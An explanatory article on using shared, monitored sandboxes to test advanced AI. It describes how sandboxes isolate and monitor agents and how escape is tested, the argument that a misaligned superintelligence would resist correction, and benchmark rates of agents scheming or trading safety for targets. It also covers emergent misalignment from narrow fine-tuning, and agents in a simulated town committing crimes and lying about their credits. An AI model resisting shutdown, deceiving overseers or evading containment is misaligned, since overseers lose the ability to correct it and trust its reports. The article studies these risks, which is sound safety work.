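# Testing advanced AI in controlled, shared environments as a response to superintelligence risk

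## What is a controlled testing environment for AI, and what would it be for?

A controlled testing environment for AI, which most researchers call a sandbox, is a monitored setting in which people run an AI system to study its behaviour while limiting its effects. AI developers already test many of their systems this way. Some researchers and policymakers want to build environments that several developers and governments would share, to reveal dangerous behaviour before it occurs in the outside world. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

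Part of the worry concerns AI systems' goals. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may match their intentions only in the situations that training covered. A mild version of this gap is easy to find in present systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a test that puts AI agents (models that use tools and work over many steps towards a given goal) under pressure to hit a performance target in 40 professional scenarios. Across twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between 12% and 67% of runs counted as misaligned because the agent put the target ahead of ethical, legal or safety constraints.

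The rest of the worry is that people might not get the chance to correct a superintelligence. If an ordinary agent wires money to the wrong account, people may be unable to recover the money, but they can still change the agent. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on, holds more resources and meets no interference. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist repair, and by assumption it would be better than its overseers at planning how. A mistake noticed only after release could then be permanent. Researchers dispute how likely this is, but if it is possible at all, there is a clear case for testing the system before release.

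Eliezer Yudkowsky, Roman Yampolskiy and others wrote about keeping an advanced AI "in a box" well before any system needed confining, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers asked whether confinement could work on an AI more intelligent than the people confining it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) Computer security, meanwhile, used the word "sandbox" for a set of limits on what an untrusted program may read, change or contact. The two ideas came together when language models acquired tools. Once a model could run commands and send messages, testing it meant giving it somewhere to act. Such tests multiplied, and Li and colleagues count two benchmarks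 of agent safety in 2023 and 40 by early 2026.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

People now use the word for simulators, for supervised field trials and for the locked-down container on a programmer's laptop. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give a definition strict enough to be useful. For these three researchers at Fujitsu Research of Europe, a sandbox is a controlled environment with explicit means of isolating a system, monitoring it, intervening and preserving evidence. An environment with no meaningful boundary does not qualify, and neither does one that yields no evidence. They write the sandbox as a list of eight parts:

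*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

Their example is a warehouse robot. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a language-model agent can write the configuration files needed to run a piece of software on a server.

*U* is the system under test, which includes the model and the tools it can use. In *FDE-Bench*, there are four tools: a command line, a tool for writing files, one for reading them, and one for submitting the result. Removing the command line would make *U* a different system with different abilities.

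The environment, *E*, is the world the agent works in. Here it is a container (a sealed-off miniature computer inside a real one) with a service for building and starting more containers.

*B* is the boundary. The agent's container is on an internal network, and all the agent's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that lets it reach the registries where programmers download standard software. So the agent can download a database package but can't reach a public forum.

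*C* covers everything the experimenters can set or disturb, such as the task, the starting files and the software versions. In a test of safety rather than skill, it might also include a forged email or a fault partway through. Singh and colleagues distinguish this full range of conditions from those used in a given test. Readers can easily mistake a result from the tested conditions for one that covers the full range.

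*M* is monitoring. The proxy keeps a log, and live probes check that the isolation holds.

*I* is the means of intervention. *FDE-Bench* has little of it and probably needs little. It limits each command to ten minutes and tears down the environment after every episode. A more dangerous system would need a person or an automatic trigger that could stop a run midway. In the robot example, a safety relay trips when the gripper's contact exceeds the permitted limits.

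*A* is the preserved evidence. When the agent submits its work, the test software copies out only the file types that the task declared, destroys the live environment, places the files over a clean copy of the project in a fresh sandbox, and runs hidden checks. Neither a program the agent left running nor its claim that everything works can raise the score. This is very good evidence of whether the configuration works, but almost no evidence of whether the agent behaved properly along the way. An evaluator would want the full record of commands to judge that.

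*R*, finally, is residual risk, meaning whatever can still go wrong despite the other parts. The isolation in *FDE-Bench* is designed to prevent accidental and opportunistic access, so the risk of a determined attack belongs in *R*. So does the risk from giving grading builds unrestricted network access. Writing down the residual risk is the least natural step, but without it readers will tend to assume that the boundary blocks everything.

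Test environments can isolate an AI agent to different degrees. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a set of tools for testing agents in August 2025. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer that hosts it, and what the model can reach over a network. For high-risk tests, AISI offers full virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly than containers do. At the time of writing, its main concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests of whether an agent could escape deliberately.

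In the AISI design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and the test software passes its commands into the sandbox and carries them out there. The sandbox therefore restricts what the model does through its tools, but not what it tells the people who read its output. For a system that might be very persuasive, what it tells people is a large part of *R*.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Several other kinds of test overlap with the sandbox, and one of them is also called a sandbox. Singh and colleagues tell them apart by their boundaries and by the conclusions their results can support.

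| Kind of test | What it fixes | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tasks, data and scoring | How systems compare on one narrow property | Safety in use, or behaviour outside its own protocol |
| Simulator | A model of the world | How a system acts and reacts, over many repeatable variations, at low risk | That the real world would respond as the model does |
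| Cyber range | A contained computer network | How attack and defence unfold under observation | Physical safety, or safety once in use |
| Regulatory sandbox | A legal process with a supervisor | How a limited trial went, with documents to prove it | That the system is technically sound |
| AI sandbox | A boundary, a record and a list of assumptions | What the system did under stated conditions | What it would do outside those conditions |

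A study supports the limit given for benchmarks in the last column. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's *W*, a statistic that equals 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a test of harmful requests but the safest on a test of resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Some disagreement is expected, since the benchmarks measure different things, and on one of them ten of the twelve models tied at zero, which leaves little to rank. Still, a buyer who looked at only one benchmark could reach the opposite conclusion about which model is safe from a buyer who looked at another.

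The regulatory sandbox is the kind most likely to mislead, because it shares a name with the technical sandbox. It is a legal arrangement under which a firm tries out a product while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one, and the EU's AI Act provides for others. A regulatory sandbox need not isolate anything technically, and Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation. The different kinds can also be combined. *FDE-Bench* is a benchmark that runs inside a technical sandbox, and a regulator could require a firm to use one during a supervised trial.

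### Limiting harm and producing evidence

A sandbox has to limit harm while the AI system runs and produce evidence about how the system would behave elsewhere. It can succeed at one and fail at the other. Singh and colleagues build their account of threats on this point, distinguishing a breach of containment, which lets harm out, from corrupted evidence, which may hurt nobody during the test but still lead to a bad decision afterward.

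The two jobs also conflict. An environment is realistic largely because of its connections, such as live websites, colleagues who answer messages, and money that buys things, but effects can escape through each of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the leakage problem in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about large networks of trading agents. They argue that full insulation would protect well but limit economic realism, so they prefer a "permeable" sandbox in which the designers define, monitor and gate every channel. A few months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had called a fully sealed sandbox useless, but that remark was about working economies, whose value lies in affecting the world. It doesn't apply to tests, which only have to inform people and can do some of that while sealed. The milder claim that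 insulation limits realism does apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that isolating an agent changes its behaviour as well as limiting the damage it can do. If isolation only limited the damage, the tension between isolation and realism would be slight. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gave agents a real browser, command line, file system and messaging platform, and tested them on more than 350 tasks. Depending on the model, agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks where safety was at stake. Li and colleagues compare results of this kind with a failure rate of 23.9% in an older test, where a language model simulates the tools, and conclude that less realistic environments make agents look safer. The comparison is weak because the tasks and models differ, and because the 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in the older test, not a typical one.

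More telling evidence comes from within a single study by Hopman and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Li and colleagues. The study tested an agent for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Removing one of the agent's tools reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. An evaluator who had left that tool out as a precaution would have reported that the model was nearly harmless. Most of the field is exposed to this kind of error, because 26 of the 40 benchmarks in the survey give agents only a restricted set of tools. Li and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that merely lacks the power to do harm.

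The same thing happens in everyday products. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how some commercial coding agents run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files, network restrictions and a quota of computing resources. Besides containing the agent, the sandbox removes irrelevant material, which simplifies the situation the model has to reason about. This helps programmers, but it gives a distorted picture of how the agent would act in a cluttered office network, and the distortion won't appear in any log.

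An isolated environment can still be realistic. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes WebArena, a web environment that researchers host on their own machines, as both realistic and repeatable, and treats controlled and live tests as complements. Evidence also needs to be repeatable so that others can check it. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) notes that the closer an environment comes to the real world, the more randomness it contains and the harder it is to run the same test twice. Strong isolation also has a practical drawback, because separate virtual machines slow testing down.

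So how much a boundary limits what testers can learn depends on the question. They can use a sealed container to find out whether an agent can repair a program, but to find out whether it would talk a stranger into handing over a password, they need a sandbox that contains strangers or good imitations of them. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule that a conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs.

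### The proposal in its parts

The proposal to study advanced AI in shared test environments has no founding text. Different groups have suggested parts of it for their own reasons. Together, these parts describe a contained, monitored platform that several organisations would share and use to look for behaviour that combines skills from different fields.

The closest thing to a full description of such an environment is the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Sandboxes and Testbeds*. The foundation wants environments in which populations of frontier agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and means of communication. They should be secure enough for researchers to study dangerous collective behaviour without risking uncontrolled deployment, and repeatable enough to compare methods. The foundation also asks for a principled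 account of when to trust a simulation's results, which most existing tests do not offer. As a funding call, the document describes what the foundation thinks is missing. It covers groups of today's agents, so applying it to superintelligence requires a further inference.

Containment and monitoring already exist on a smaller scale. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses 400 test cases in contained environments to simulate how people might lose control of an agent during a long task. The cases cover four areas of risk, including covert scheming, with five scenarios per area and 20 variants of each scenario. To guard against biased interpretation afterwards, the designers specify in advance which traces in tool use, file changes, logs and outputs would show that the risky behaviour occurred and whether the agent hid it. They derived the scenarios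 from behaviour documented in earlier studies, then extended them to related settings. A suite built this way is good at finding known kinds of problems in new models, but it can miss kinds that nobody has yet seen.

*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a modest working model of a shared environment, a platform in Finland where companies and a university run AI experiments side by side. The platform keeps the organisations separate, routes experiments through approval steps and stores the decisions as lasting records, so that projects can reuse and compare each other's evidence. It is meant for industrial trials, and nothing on it is especially dangerous. In safety testing, organisations have so far shared mostly software. For example, AISI helped the evaluation group METR and a US government centre adopt its toolkit.

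Finally, the proposal targets cross-domain behaviour, which combines abilities from different fields, such as programming and persuasion, or carries them over from one field to another. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company Emergence AI's account of its own platform, argues that certifying agents in isolation leaves open questions that only a continuously running environment with many agents can answer. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives a harmless example in which one agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures from them, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would not have measured what the group could do.

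## Why would behaviour that crosses domains need its own tests?

Most tests of AI systems cover one subject at a time. An evaluator may test an agent's programming, persuasiveness and knowledge of biology separately and still miss dangerous behaviour. The agent may combine these skills, training on one narrow task may have changed how it behaves in unrelated ones, or many agents working together may do things that none of them does alone. Researchers have studied the effects of narrow training in controlled experiments, but most of what they know about combined skills and large groups of agents comes from incidents.

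### Combining skills

Suppose someone tells an agent to get into a company's network. Separate tests have estimated a 10% chance that it can break in through the software and a 10% chance that it can talk an employee into handing over a password. If the two are independent, the agent succeeds 1% of the time when the job requires both and 19% of the time when either is enough (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one attempt helps the other, for instance because the employee mentions which software the company runs, the success rate could be higher still. The same two scores fit all these cases, so an evaluator who has only the scores can't tell how dangerous the agent is.

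A single-subject test also limits which skills the agent can use. A programming test usually has nobody to persuade, and its grader checks only whether the program works. Evaluators separate programming from persuasion for convenience, but an agent pursuing a goal has no particular reason to use only one of them. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a security test at AISI in which agents created fake human identities to deceive people.

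One incident shows that agents can cross from one domain to another, but not how often they do. To measure how often this happens, evaluators would have to give the same agent the same goal many times, with and without people to talk to, and compare the results.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that this can change a model's behaviour well beyond that job. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

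*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Two models can therefore learn to write nearly identical insecure code but behave very differently outside coding, and a test of their code would not tell them apart.

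In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They generated 6,000 questions for each field and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

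Training on wrong answers in each of the eight fields produced a similar degree of misalignment, and training on correct answers produced none. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the training data. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, that version scored 7% on the misalignment test because of bad answers in a few narrow areas.

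Later experiments indicate the size of the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each narrowly fine-tuned in medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Those figures come from deliberately bad data, and ordinary data seems less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In the same study, models that had learned to exploit scoring flaws in real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. The damage is also easy to undo, at least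 in the laboratory. Training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the model to find out why training it on bad advice about cars would make it recommend bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed. This left ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, fine-tuning brings out a type of character that the model had already learned to imitate, along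 with that character's other habits.

Research in 2026 has mostly supported the idea that the effect works through such characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the team searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of internal directions that existed before any fine-tuning, and reports that blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as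 45.4%.

It is less clear why training makes a model bad in general, when the model could simply learn to give bad advice about cars. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad at one thing and fits the training data better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule to try to steer a model to a different solution, but found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and left the model better behaved in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question open, because each explanation rests on a different mix of data, models and training methods, and nobody has been able to test the explanations against each other.

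Whatever the cause, evaluators need to test a fine-tuned model outside the subject of its fine-tuning, and on more than a few questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that the misalignment varies from question to question. They also need to look for more than one kind of misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

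Emergent misalignment is a good reason to test models across subjects, but a much weaker reason to build a large shared environment for those tests. Wang and colleagues found it with 44 written questions, and the toxic-persona feature sometimes revealed it before the questions did.

### Many agents together

The case for a large environment is stronger when many agents work together. In September 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to British lawmakers about an incident that July, in which OpenAI agents under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He was most worried that large numbers of agents, by communicating, had produced behaviour that no single agent could have managed. He said standard tests use one AI system rather than thousands. His remarks appear in Armenian in mitk.am's *Խուսափելով արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության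 հետ կապված մղձավանջից* (2026) and partly in Romanian in a report by the broadcaster Antena 3, which credits Politico for the interviews. According to both, the experts interviewed want developers to test many agents together instead of one by one.

Some of the risk a group adds comes simply from the number of agents. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who tests it alone 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour. But CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at roughly 1,200. If each of that many agents independently has the same one-in-1,000 chance, the probability that at least one does something dangerous is about 70%. And if the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery may become available to all the others.

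Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes swarms partly as a way of turning more computing power into better results, by splitting a job that would overwhelm one agent's limited working memory. A single agent with enough time and memory might do much of the same work, and evaluators could estimate how much by giving one agent a larger computing budget. But the agents also organised themselves into teams without instructions, and some made sacrifices for the group. Evaluators can't observe this kind of behaviour by testing an agent alone, however long the test runs, because it has no team to join.

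OpenAI also now sometimes trains its models among other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together, according to company researcher Noam Brown, as reported by Understanding AI. This helps explain the cooperation, since it grew out of something the developer rewarded. It also makes tests of a model on its own less informative, because the test conditions are quite unlike part of its training. Understanding AI raises two further worries, that swarms may be prone to groupthink and that cooperative agents may be easy to exploit when they meet agents working for someone else. To study the second, evaluators would have to mix agents with different instructions, preferably from different developers, rather than just run many copies of one model.

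Regulators, like testers, have so far examined one system at a time. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, compares the EU's AI Act, which evaluates individual models, to financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, which examined individual banks rather than the financial system. The comparison is apt in one respect, since every bank can look sound on its own books while all of them depend on each other. But bank examiners had decades of records of how banks lend to one another, and nobody has comparable records for AI agents. Guidance is starting to cover more than single systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which has Russell on its steering committee, includes "multi-agent stability" among its principles for testing and deployment.

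The result of a group test may depend on how many agents take part, which models they run on and how they can communicate. Good behaviour by ten agents is therefore weak evidence that 1,200 would behave well. Evaluators also can't predict the larger group's behaviour by testing every pair, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs.

### The dispute over emergence

People who want tests of this kind often say they are looking for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody specified and that did not appear in tests of the separate parts. AI researchers also use "emergence" to mean an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the second is controversial.

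*AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that large models mostly improve gradually across their whole range of skills as developers scale them up. Occasionally, though, an ability appears or improves sharply, such as answering questions in Farsi or doing complex arithmetic. If such jumps are real, nobody can safely infer from one model what the next, larger one will be able to do.

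Sceptics reply that some of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Imagine a task of 20 steps in which a single mistake ruins the result, and assume that mistakes are independent. A steady improvement on each step then looks like a leap on the whole task:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who scored only finished tasks would report that the ability appeared almost suddenly, even though scoring each step would have shown it developing for years.

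If the sceptics are right, evaluators could in principle measure how well today's models perform each step and forecast when the whole task will become possible. But evaluators would need to know the steps first, and while they do for a familiar task like long multiplication, they usually don't for a plan that an agent assembles from programming, persuasion and finance. The assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently is also wrong if the agent can notice its mistakes and go back. And the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, because the worst harm tends to come from plans that succeed.

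So the case for running whole tasks on each new model holds up whichever side is right. The dispute matters for a different claim, that dangerous abilities will arrive without any warning. That claim is true only if the jumps are real, or at least if the underlying improvement is in something nobody thought to measure.

Results on emergent misalignment also depend on the metric. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. This is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 27% and 34%. But it doesn't explain away the effect, since the same grader found misalignment after training on wrong advice and none after training on correct advice. Loss of ability might explain some dangerous health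 tips, but it is a poor explanation for a suggestion to rob a bank.

### Counting the combinations

Evaluators could test combinations of domains by writing more tests. Suppose they divide an agent's abilities into eight domains, including programming, persuasion, finance and biology. Eight domains give 28 pairs and 56 triples, because *n* domains have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. At 100 runs per combination, the pairs need 2,800 runs and the triples 5,600.

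A well-equipped laboratory could manage that. If each run took an hour, 100 machines would finish all 8,400 in three and a half days. But if the behaviour doesn't appear in 100 runs of a combination, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of runs under the conditions they tested. The Centre for Future Generations makes the same point about lying, that a model that tells no lies in 100 tests has shown its honesty only in those 100 scenarios. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs per combination, or 84,000 for the pairs and 168,000 for the triples.

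Writing the tests is probably a bigger problem than computing time, because somebody has to design each task so that the combination arises naturally, and has to know what misbehaviour would look like in it. The eight domains are also a guess. With 20 domains there would be 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that researchers don't know how many abilities a model has, so there may be combinations that no evaluator has thought to test.

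An open-ended environment avoids much of this work. The evaluators build one setting that contains code to write, people or imitation people to talk to, money to spend and so on, then give the agent a goal and let it choose its methods. This makes all 247 possible combinations of two or more of the eight domains available at once, which is part of the attraction of long-running simulated societies such as Emergence World. It also focuses the search on the combinations the agent tends to use. However, an available combination may never occur. If an agent solves every problem by writing code and never speaks to anyone, the evaluators learn nothing about its persuasion.

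Models are harder to compare in an open environment than on a fixed list of tasks, where every model faces the same situations. In an open environment, one model may get a chance to deceive someone in its first hour while another never does, so a lower count of deceptions may only mean fewer opportunities. Suppose one model deceives people in 10% of the situations where deception would help it, and another in 20%. With 100 such situations each, the gap is about twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), which is just enough to take seriously. If only 20 of each model's 100 runs lead to such a situation, the gap is smaller than the standard error, and the evaluators can't tell which model is more honest.

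Groups of agents make the problem worse, because each agent's situation depends on what all the others have done. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges a trade-off between running realistic numbers of agents and capturing how the most advanced ones behave. It suggests using smaller models that imitate the large ones but need less compute. It also invites proposals for common methods of logging what many agents do, which would make it easier to compare results from different testbeds. The smaller models would need to be checked against the large ones, because a small model that imitates a large one closely in conversation might still organise a team differently.

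Evaluators can regain some ability to compare models by following open-environment tests with fixed ones. When an agent does something worrying in the open environment, they can reconstruct the situation that led to it, turn it into a fixed task and run that task 100 times on every model. This would compare the models fairly on that one behaviour, but a model that tends to reach the same goal in another way could pass without being any safer.

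## What have simulated societies of AI agents shown?

In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI placed five groups of ten AI agents in separate copies of a virtual town, Emergence World, for 15 days. Four groups each ran on a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four. One group added 32 articles to its constitution and committed no crimes, while another was extinct within four days. The company concluded that safety depends on the whole group of agents rather than on each model alone. Its evidence for this is weak, but the runs revealed some behaviour that a shorter test would have missed.

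### The town and its rules

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and agents can take some actions only in specific places. Emergence AI gave the agents more than 120 tools for tasks such as sending messages, writing blog posts, running code and searching the internet. The weather follows New York's, and the news is live. Each agent keeps a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, so events from the first day can still affect its actions on the last day.

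Agents constantly lose energy, and one that runs out "dies" and takes no further part. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by winning its peers' vote on who has achieved the most. It can also ask for credits or steal them. Agents govern themselves by voting on proposals, which need 70% support to pass and can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

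Every group had the same ten roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. A crime was a successful punch, theft or arson. Agents had a separate tool for each, described to them as illegal to use.

The company's paper and blog post give these results:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Lies confirmed by records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
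| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Most active, about 55% in favour | 12 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and agreed so often that the company calls their voting a rubber stamp. The Gemini agents all survived, though Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts among them. The Grok agents began fighting within hours. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* (2026) lists their crimes as 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

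Emergence AI's blog post reported 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the agent-by-agent figures in its paper add up to 237. The company doesn't explain the difference. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in one part of the text and 56 in another. These errors are too small to affect the contrast between the Claude and Gemini worlds, but they matter for any argument that depends on a few crimes.

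The company also applies its labels inconsistently. It defines "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents, which happened in the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds, but it applied the label only to the Grok world. It called the GPT-5-mini world dysfunctional and the mixed world complex.

### Lies in the peaceful world

The Claude world had no crimes, so a test that counted only crimes would have given it a perfect score, but it had the most confirmed lies. In nearly all of these lies, an agent told others it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the town's records showed it still had some.

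The Claude agents may not have been less honest than the others, though. They lived longer than the Grok agents, so they had more time to lie. They told 18 lies in 15 days, or about 1.2 a day, while the Grok agents told four in four days, or one a day. The company also counted a false claim sent to five agents as five lies.

Emergence AI looked for the lies by having a Gemini model read every action and flag possible deception, then checking the flags against records of payments, votes and other actions. In the mixed world, the checks confirmed 12 of 28 flags, rejected seven and could not settle nine. Some of the rejected flags, in this world and others, were on truthful reports of theft or arson, which evaluators would have counted as lies if they had relied on the model alone.

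### Is safety a property of the group?

The company's main argument is that agents behaved differently when they shared a world with other models. It reports in its blog post that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but began using intimidation and theft in the mixed world. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The details in the paper are less dramatic. The mixed world had two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade. Lovely committed no crimes, and Kade committed none until the tenth day. By then Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. In 4,122 actions, Kade's only offences were threatening Flora once and stealing credits from it twice. The threat shouldn't count as a crime under the company's own definition.

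One outburst is not enough evidence to establish that Kade had changed. In the all-Claude world, the agent with the same name and role took 1,826 actions. If it had been just as likely to lash out, at a rate of one outburst per 4,122 actions, it would still have had about a 64% chance of never doing so.

Nobody burned down a home in the all-Claude world, either. Kade may have picked up its neighbours' norms, or Claude agents may retaliate against anyone who attacks them, whatever the local norms. Experimenters could test this by having a scripted character burn down an agent's home in an otherwise peaceful all-Claude town. If the agent retaliated, Kade's behaviour could be explained without supposing that it had learned from its peers.

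Grok provides better evidence that the group affects behavior, although its agents behaved better in the mixed world. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok world and 0.4% in the mixed one. At the all-Grok rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed world would have committed about 105 crimes, but they committed ten. However, crimes in the all-Grok world came in chains of retaliation, so one early punch may account for many later crimes. Grok also played only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both took part in the first fights in the all-Grok world. A fairer comparison would match the agents by role.

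The company's explanation is also too flexible. It attributes the Grok agents' restraint to a law-abiding majority around them, but says the Claude agents in the same world were surrounded by a majority that often broke the law. The figures fit a law-abiding majority, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The company also suggests that the mixed world's crime count may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents are a simpler explanation.

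Emergence AI ran each world several times and reports that the overall pattern held, but it published figures from only one run of each. Because the ten agents in a world react to each other all day, they are closer to one observation than to ten, so the published figures compare five single cases. The company accepts this limit and makes no statistical claim about which model is best. The previous section gave good reasons to test agents in groups, and Kade's three offences add little to them.

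### What a crime in the game measures

The company's instructions to the agents encouraged conflict. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, just before a warning that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and its suggested methods included physical confrontations. The company told the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". The arson tool was described as being for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

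All the groups had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why the groups differed, but they may explain why crime was so common. Models may also differ in how readily they play a dramatic character when a prompt offers them one. If so, the crime counts partly measure this tendency, and a model that burns down a virtual library because the story seems to call for it might still be careful with a company's files.

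The same doubt applies to the most widely reported episode. Two agents, Mira and Flora, became a couple, committed arson and grew disillusioned with the town, and Mira eventually cast the deciding vote to remove itself. Emergence AI calls this a milestone for research on groups of agents. But the prompt had told every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, and to show strong feelings through physical action. Language models are also trained on many stories about doomed lovers, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior came from two weeks of acting independently.

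It is unclear whether lying was against the rules. The company's paper lists deception among the explicit prohibitions but later defines it as something that breaks no explicit rule.

To measure the effect of the instructions, experimenters could run the town again without rewarding violence, or put the same models in an ordinary office with similar temptations, such as a colleague's unguarded budget. If Gemini agents still broke far more rules than Claude agents, the difference would be much more likely to matter outside the game.

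### The company's interest, and how the results spread

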